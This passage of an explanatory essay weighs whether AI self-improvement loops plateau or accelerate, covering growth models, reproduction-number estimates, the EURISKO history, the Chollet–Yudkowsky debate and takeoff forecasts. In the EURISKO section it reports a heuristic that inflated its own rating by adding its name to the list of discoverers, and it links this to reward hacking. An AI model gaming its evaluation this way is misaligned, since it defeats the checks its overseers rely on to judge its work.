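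This suggests a more modest role for the plateau argument. A takeoff could happen in AI research tasks with reliable checks, such as making a training run cheaper, while broader abilities lagged behind. The gap might not last, because a system built to do well on narrow benchmarks could discover something that also improves broader abilities, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

### Why a vertical asymptote needs ever shorter generations

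The growth equation lets A feed back on itself continuously, but real improvements arrive in steps. Developers must design, train, test and deploy a system before it can help with the next one. Ord's main result is that these steps make a vertical asymptote much harder to reach.

Under the equation dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after one unit of time if it starts at 1. If growth instead happens in steps, with each trip around the loop adding A² to A, the first five trips take A from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. At six months per trip, this takes two and a half years, and A is still finite after every trip. This holds for any formula for the size of the gains, because only finitely many trips fit into any period if each one takes at least some minimum time.

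Ord proves that, when growth comes in steps, A has a vertical asymptote only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. **Infinitely many trips fit into a finite time.** The generation times must shrink towards zero so quickly that their sum is finite. Times of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on add up to 4 years. Times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit.
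2. **A grows without bound over those trips.** Adding 1 to A on every trip is enough. The gains can even shrink, as long as their total has no limit.

Doing better on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. The example of 2 years, 1 year and 6 months comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AIs doing research would keep doubling the speed of the computers they ran on.

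Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better pre-training process takes months. An agent can rewrite its own software in seconds, but he expects the improvements to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. The possible plateau in AIDE² is consistent with that expectation.

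He therefore considers a path with four phases plausible:

1. Efficiency grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth continues at a much faster but steady exponential rate.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

This rules out infinite growth but not a fast takeoff. With the one-month generations in the earlier example, A would grow more than 4,000-fold in a year without coming near an asymptote. Ord adds that even a simple tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of human-paced progress into each year, could be dangerous.

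### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks a related question: whether a small gain in AI research ability produces a larger or a smaller gain on the next trip around the loop. The answer depends on a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

R = χa / σ

The gain a measures how strongly a more capable AI could raise research productivity. The closure χ is the share of that potential that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. The hardening σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they shrink.

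Self-training plateaus could lower R in two ways. If a loop produced more material that failed its checks, χ would fall, and if it ran out of useful problems, σ would rise. A new network design or training method could lower σ again and start another period of amplification.

In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a is 3 throughout. At the start, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, so R is 0.75. As AI improves, more of its contributions reach the next system, and R rises to about 1.06 when χ is 0.88 and σ is 2.5. By the time AI reaches human level, χ is 0.99 but σ has doubled to 4, so R is back to about 0.74. The loop amplifies its own gains for a while and then stops amplifying them, but the lead it has built up remains.

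The scenarios in the table all have the same ceiling and differ only in a. Human-level AI is at 50% of the ceiling, and superintelligence is at 80%.

| Recursive gain (a) | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The second stage takes from less than six months to 72 years, even though every scenario levels off at the same height. Takeoff speed therefore depends on the strength of the feedback below the plateau as well as on the plateau's height.

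Feedback also matters when R is below 1. With a gain of 0.5, the loop never amplifies itself, but superintelligence still arrives about 22 years sooner than it would without AI's help.

These durations are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the starting pace so that human-level AI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, in line with a survey of experts. He says that no direct estimates exist yet for a, for the rate at which research gets harder, or for how χ rises, so he picked values that produce contrasting cases.

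Generation time limits the speed here too. When research is very fast, small gains grow at a rate of about ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay before an improvement leads to better research. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, gains double every six months. More researchers or chips can't raise the rate unless they shorten the delay.

In the model, an outside input such as compute can also limit the speed of takeoff. Suppose superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and the compute available grows by about 28% a year. If developers have twice as much as they need when they reach human level, compute would take roughly 16 more years to reach the required level, compared with the 12 years the software would need in the scenario with a gain of 3. If they have eight times as much, compute would not slow them down.

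Finally, Burtsev considers several laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each gain at one also produces 0.4 of a gain at the other. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1, so their gains amplify, although neither laboratory could achieve this alone. An advance in one laboratory may therefore restart a stalled loop in another, which weakens premise (4).

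### Whether the feedback is strong enough

The growth equation predicts acceleration if the return to research, λ/β, is above 1. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) look at how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms. They conclude that if AI automated the research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and produce extremely fast progress even without more chips.

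Eth and Davidson discuss two obstacles that the simple equation ignores. Training a system from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often takes a lot of compute. They think there may be ways around both, partly because better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient. They suggest that training runs and experiments could therefore get progressively faster. Ord agrees that this would shorten the generation time but expects that time to reach a minimum.

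A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), adds a ceiling to the model by estimating how far software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that AI would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress at about 20%. So some of the people who take a software explosion most seriously already assume that it would level off, and they disagree with the sceptics about how much progress would happen first.

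Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback that exists now, while people still do much of the work. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, one that continues without any growth in human labour or compute, multiplies three quantities:

1. **The return to research.** They estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year, and so has research effort. A return of 1 follows, because efficiency has grown as fast as effort.
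2. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
3. **The effect of capability on research effort.** This is the share by which one more ECI point increases the amount of effective research, and it is the hardest to estimate.

The loop sustains itself only if a 1% gain in efficiency leads to at least another 1% gain. The extra 0.065 points must therefore raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

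To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger.

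On these figures, the feedback is a little under 60% as strong as the threshold requires. Staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive over those 16 points to meet it. The real shortfall is probably larger, because the fourfold figure is very likely too high, according to the paper, and because human labour is only one input to research. A true gain of twofold would be about 4% per point.

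The threshold is also uncertain. The paper lists other estimates of how quickly algorithmic efficiency grows, and using them in the same formula changes the result considerably.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough, but 4% would not. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If this means research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

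In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose". They say that bottlenecks on data, compute or experiments could make an acceleration fizzle out, but that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming. They also say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Ord also cautions that a measurement at today's level of A can neither confirm nor exclude an eventual explosion in growth, because that depends on how the feedback behaves at every later level. The gain per ECI point could be too small now but become large enough after a few more generations, or be large enough now and later shrink.

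Repeated measurements would still help judge the plateau argument. If stalled loops were starting to limit AI research, each additional ECI point should add less to research effort than the one before, unless progress elsewhere made up for it. Cunningham and colleagues think each point has been adding more. Their evidence is mostly reports from the companies' own staff, and they ask the companies to publish their split of research spending between people, experiments and AI agents so that outsiders can check.

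## What forecasters have concluded from plateaus

The growth models require quantities that nobody has measured directly, so many forecasters reason from past cases. One common argument, which is older than self-training, is that self-improving AI will stall because an earlier program did. For decades, researchers built learning programs that stopped improving at a disappointingly low level, and some came to call the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". The best known of these programs is EURISKO, which could revise its own rules.

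### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, designed EURISKO to fix a weakness in his earlier program, AM. AM looked for mathematical concepts by making small changes to definitions written in the programming language Lisp. For example, replacing "set" with "list" turned a definition of a set of sets into one of a list of lists. Haase (1987) recalls in *Discovery Systems* that super-intelligent machines seemed within reach when AM appeared in 1976, but no automated super-mathematicians followed.

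*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) explains why AM worked at first and then slowed down. Many mathematical concepts have short definitions in Lisp, so a small change often produces another meaningful concept. As AM built on its own discoveries, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and fewer of the changes were useful. AM also couldn't invent new heuristics, the rules of thumb it used to choose which changes to try.

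EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so it could apply them to one another. One heuristic was to generalise anything that had often succeeded. EURISKO applied it to another successful heuristic by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or", but the new version was no better. EURISKO then wrote a rule against that kind of change.

For years, though, most of the heuristics the program wrote were useless. Lenat traced the problem to their format. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, which could run to more than a page of code, and small changes to that much code nearly always break it. He split these parts into many smaller ones with specific purposes, which cut the average part from 60 lines to 3. After that, a high percentage of changes produced valid heuristics.

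The program's best-known success was in a wargame where players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. It won again in 1982 under changed rules. Lenat had entered 146 concepts about the game by hand, and EURISKO tested its designs in simulated battles for more than a thousand hours of computing time. The rules of the game gave it an outside signal, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero.

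EURISKO had more trouble when it modified itself. Its changes to its own control code always caused bugs. Lenat found that one new heuristic had quickly earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. This is the same kind of reward hacking that Shafayat and colleagues saw in majority voting. Lenat solved this by keeping a small amount of code that the program could not change.

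He also said that if such a program learns from a simulator that follows Newton's physics, it may rediscover Newton's laws but can't discover Einstein's. This is an early version of the limit reading, although the loop has an outside signal, and the limit comes from that signal.

### Three explanations for one stall

In the 1983 paper, Lenat reported growing success rather than a plateau, and he planned to concentrate on designing three-dimensional computer chips. He later became more pessimistic. According to the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, Lenat concluded from EURISKO that AI programs learn slowly because they know so little, and that researchers overrate the importance of a program's design.

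Lenat thought that learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, so a system needs a large stock of knowledge before it can learn much for itself. From 1984, his team therefore wrote down common-sense knowledge by hand for a system called Cyc. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that the team had entered about a million general assertions, such as that you have to be awake to eat.

Yudkowsky gave a different explanation in 2008. He thought EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, but that it stalled because its improvements didn't lead to enough further improvements. He argued that it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people search for solutions efficiently. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation. He added that an explosion driven by better designs is less plausible if knowledge matters more than design.

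These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the format of the heuristics was the problem, engineers can fix it. If the program knew too little, progress depends on how quickly it gains knowledge. If it lacked insight, self-improvement may make no progress until some threshold and then become very fast. The stall fits all three explanations, so we can't use it to choose between the forecasts.

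Later events support part of Lenat's explanation. Language models became far more capable than EURISKO after learning from enormous amounts of text, which suggests that knowledge was a large part of what EURISKO lacked. But Hanson had expected AI to be able to use Cyc's organised knowledge well before it could use ordinary human writing, and the reverse happened. Researchers got past the problem with a method that owed little to EURISKO or Cyc.

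In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky also argued more generally that a self-improving process should either flatline or blow up, because steady growth in between needs exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Phil Goetz objected that returns diminish quickly when research stays on one subject, so an AI that kept studying how to improve itself would need exponentially more resources to keep up its pace. Yudkowsky replied that history nearly rules out such steep diminishing returns, and that an AI would remove any other obstacle.

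The growth equation suggests that the middle ground is wider than Yudkowsky thought. Only steady exponential growth needs an exact balance, while a wide range of values gives growth that keeps slowing but never stops. Over a few decades, that growth could look much like ordinary human progress.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2017, François Chollet, who created the neural network software Keras, published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. His argument has four main steps:

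1. Most human problem-solving ability lies in tools, books and institutions rather than in individual brains, so a better brain alone would not achieve much more.
2. Systems that improve themselves are already common. Robots help to make better robots, and investors earn returns on their earlier returns.
3. When one part of such a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks, and opposing forces appear.
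4. Such systems therefore tend to improve in a straight line or an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off.

Chollet's main example was science. He argued that physics progressed about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was not advancing much faster than in 1920.

Yudkowsky pointed to world GDP, which feeds back into its own growth and has grown exponentially, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He argued that the economy has kept growing, and did not run out of wheat in 1200, because people deliberately work around bottlenecks. He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress looked linear but blamed human bureaucracies, and he noted that people can't copy knowledge from one brain to another.

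His other main example was AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go from scratch in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. He saw no strong reason why a system couldn't do the same for scientific reasoning.

World GDP is a good counterexample to Chollet's general rule. It is weaker evidence for a fast takeoff, because the economy has grown by only a few percent a year in modern times, partly because of population growth. AlphaGo Zero shows how far a self-training loop can go beyond human ability before it levels off, but like AlphaZero, it was corrected by the rules of the game.

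Yudkowsky also considered what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but still ran their experiments on ordinary computers. He guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast. Nobody has tested this number, but the example counters Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. It also illustrates how a bottleneck could remove 95% of the speed-up and still leave rapid progress.

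### Why a series of plateaus can produce steady growth

Chollet and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different things. A single method can follow an S-curve while the field keeps improving, because new methods replace those that have levelled off. Lenat had noticed this pattern in research. He wrote that a field often seems to stagnate until a burst of discovery opens up new work, so a program that drops a topic when it levels off will make only superficial discoveries.

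Suppose researchers find one new training method a year, and each method adds 8 points to a score in its first year and half the previous year's gain in every later year. Each method's total gain then levels off at 16 points.

| Year | First method | Second method | Third method | Fourth method | Total gain that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | – | – | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | – | – | 12 |
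| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | – | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 |

If new methods keep coming, the yearly gain approaches 16 points, even though each method levels off. If researchers find no fifth method, the gain drops to 7.5 points in year 5 and 3.75 in year 6. The scores up to year 4 are the same in both cases, so forecasters can't use them to tell which will happen.

To conclude from one stalled loop that self-improving AI will stall, forecasters would therefore also have to assume either that researchers will run out of new methods or that all the methods depend on a resource that is running out. For self-training, the obvious candidate for that resource is outside signal. A shortage would slow every method that needs correction from outside, and new training methods would help only if they needed less outside signal.

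The overall record shows no levelling off so far. The research organisation Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index grew by about 15 points a year from April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, found growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

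In the same period, researchers published the results on stalled loops and entropy collapse described earlier. Either the companies found ways around such stalls, or the stalls didn't affect the methods that mattered most. The index records only final scores, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Its steadiness is also hard to interpret because inputs were growing quickly. According to Tom's Hardware, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Steady gains from rapidly rising spending are consistent with sharply diminishing returns, which would matter a great deal if spending slowed.

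A straight line on this index can reflect exponential improvement in the underlying technology. Under Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how algorithmic efficiency affects the index, if efficiency alone produced all the progress, a gain of 15 points a year would mean that efficiency grew about tenfold every year. Whether progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends partly on the scale used.

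### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a more recent case for slow takeoff in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He thinks AI is already improving AI and expects rapid progress for a year or more, but he doesn't expect it to run away. For that to happen, he argues, three conditions must hold:

1. The loop is closed, meaning that models can keep improving themselves and producing better models.
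2. The loop amplifies itself, so each model brings a bigger improvement than the last.
3. The loop keeps running without losing efficiency.

He calls a process "closed" when it no longer depends on people, though it may still include experiments and other outside signals. He expects three kinds of friction to undermine these conditions and make progress look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

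**Automatable research is too narrow.** Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and a model with a lower error isn't always more useful. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. AutoML, a set of techniques for automatically choosing network designs and settings, drew great enthusiasm during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job.

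Kirgis and colleagues' experiment supports Lambert, since their agents did all the engineering but chose poor research directions. The strongest objection is that many narrow improvements may be enough. AIDE²'s gains carried over to outside benchmarks, and METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic covers a period when people still chose the projects. Lambert could reply that a twofold gain fits his forecast, because he expects AI to speed up research and denies only that the gains will keep compounding.

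**More agents bring diminishing returns.** Lambert says that similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and that a researcher who benefits from 4 agents may not be able to find enough useful work for 40. He illustrates this with Amdahl's law from computer design. If a share p of a job can be divided among N workers, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 90% of the work can be divided among agents, 10 agents finish it 5.3 times as fast as one agent, and 1,000 agents finish it 9.9 times as fast. Adding more agents can't raise the speedup above 10 times.

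The formula assumes that p stays fixed, but better models may raise it. If agents learned to plan and supervise one another so that 99% of the work could be divided, the limit would rise from 10 to 100. Individual models can also improve. MIRI cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who discussed their moves online. The game supports Lambert's view that large groups work together inefficiently, but it also shows that one stronger player can outperform thousands of weaker ones.

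Lambert expects people at AI companies to keep deciding which experiments get computing power, and he expects those decisions to involve politics. Early AI-led improvements use less than a million dollars' worth of resources a day, but he thinks companies are unlikely to give AI models billions of dollars' worth of compute to run research alone.

This may limit AI's independence more than the speed of research. A company can keep a person in charge of every large experiment and still move quickly if approval takes a day and the experiment takes a month. The delay would matter more if experiments became much shorter. Lambert thinks this friction slows improvement only slightly.

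His forecast also depends on where new methods come from. He thinks AI will make the industry much better at "hill climbing", or steadily improving on what already works, but may not produce the breakthroughs that start new S-curves. His examples of past S-curves are scaling models up to GPT-4 in 2023 and the reasoning models that followed. If he is right, AI would use up the gains from each method faster without finding the next one any sooner, so each burst of progress would be shorter.

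The main weakness is that he also calls experiments the "fundamental units of progress" and expects AI to make them faster and more numerous. If breakthroughs come partly from running more experiments, AI should make breakthroughs more frequent even if people still have the important ideas. He doesn't estimate how much more frequent, and the history of AutoML is little help in estimating this because those tools couldn't form hypotheses or write code.

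### AI 2027 and later timelines

Some forecasters who expect a fast takeoff rely on AI generating its own training data. The best-known example is AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. As Transformer describes it, AI first becomes good enough at coding and AI research to automate its own development. Within months, it generates the data and environments to train its successors and develops a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. It then learns new fields mostly from synthetic data, as Davidson also expects.

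The scenario's fictional company, OpenBrain, also trains its model continually, updating it every day on data produced by the previous day's version. It filters the data for quality and pays people to record themselves doing long tasks. The loop is therefore not closed, and it has some features that helped in the experiments, such as selection and a growing variety of tasks.

But the loop would have to run for months without peaking and declining as R-Zero did, or at least its developers would have to fix each stall quickly. The scenario assumes they can do so. It is one detailed story, so its account of synthetic data reflects what its writers consider plausible and is not evidence that such a loop would work.

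Critics of such scenarios question whether data from digital environments can prepare an AI for the physical world. They argue that models don't understand messy situations well enough to simulate them, and can't learn to understand them without realistic data. Transformer gives the example of self-driving cars, which also practise by self-play in simulation but have taken decades to develop because real-world testing is slow. Reed and Davidson's dispute over data is about how quickly AI could overcome this problem.

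Kokotajlo has changed his timelines twice since the AI 2027 scenario appeared, first extending them by a few years and then shortening them by 11 months. In April 2026, he, Lifland and Halstead published *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. It estimates that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

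This kind of forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. Suppose AI can do 16-hour tasks and the forecaster expects research to be automated once AI can do 2,000-hour tasks, about a year of work. That takes seven doublings. At seven months per doubling, the average METR found for 2019–2025, they would take just over four years. At 4.25 months, they would take about two and a half years.

Such a forecast doesn't need to model self-training separately, because any effect of stalled loops on the tested models is already part of the trend. Its weak point is measurement. METR said in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have already reached that level. A real slowdown or acceleration beyond 16 hours could therefore go unnoticed for some time.

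### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected it in 2047.

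These dates are much later than the ones in scenarios like AI 2027, but the two groups are forecasting different events. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could automate most AI research before meeting that standard. A forecaster could therefore expect automated research early and AGI late, but would have to explain why the automated researchers took so long to master the remaining occupations. Plateaus in areas where results can't be checked reliably would be one explanation.

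In a separate report on AI research, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is a reason to distrust the panel's median. But benchmarks mostly measure tasks with clear answers, so better-than-expected results don't show that AI will soon meet the panel's definition.

### How often forecasters cite stalled self-training

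Forecasts of takeoff speed rely much less on self-training plateaus than the plateaus' prominence in the argument suggests. Chollet based his case on science, economics and other self-reinforcing systems. Lambert relies on how companies train models and organise research. He remarks that agents propose similar solutions, which is close to the problem of falling variety, but he doesn't cite the self-training experiments. The sceptics in Transformer's article worry about missing data and slow real-world testing, and the article doesn't mention any self-training loop that stalled.

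The exceptions are popular articles such as Hackaday's, which goes well beyond the research it draws on.

Forecasters have good reasons to give these experiments little weight. Most used small open models for a few rounds, while the forecasts concern companies that combine many methods and can switch to others when one stops working. The experiments would deserve more weight if several large developers reported that their methods had stalled at about the same time, for the same reason, and that new sources of correction had not helped. Such a stall would also show up in the aggregate trends, but only after the gains from earlier methods had begun to run out.
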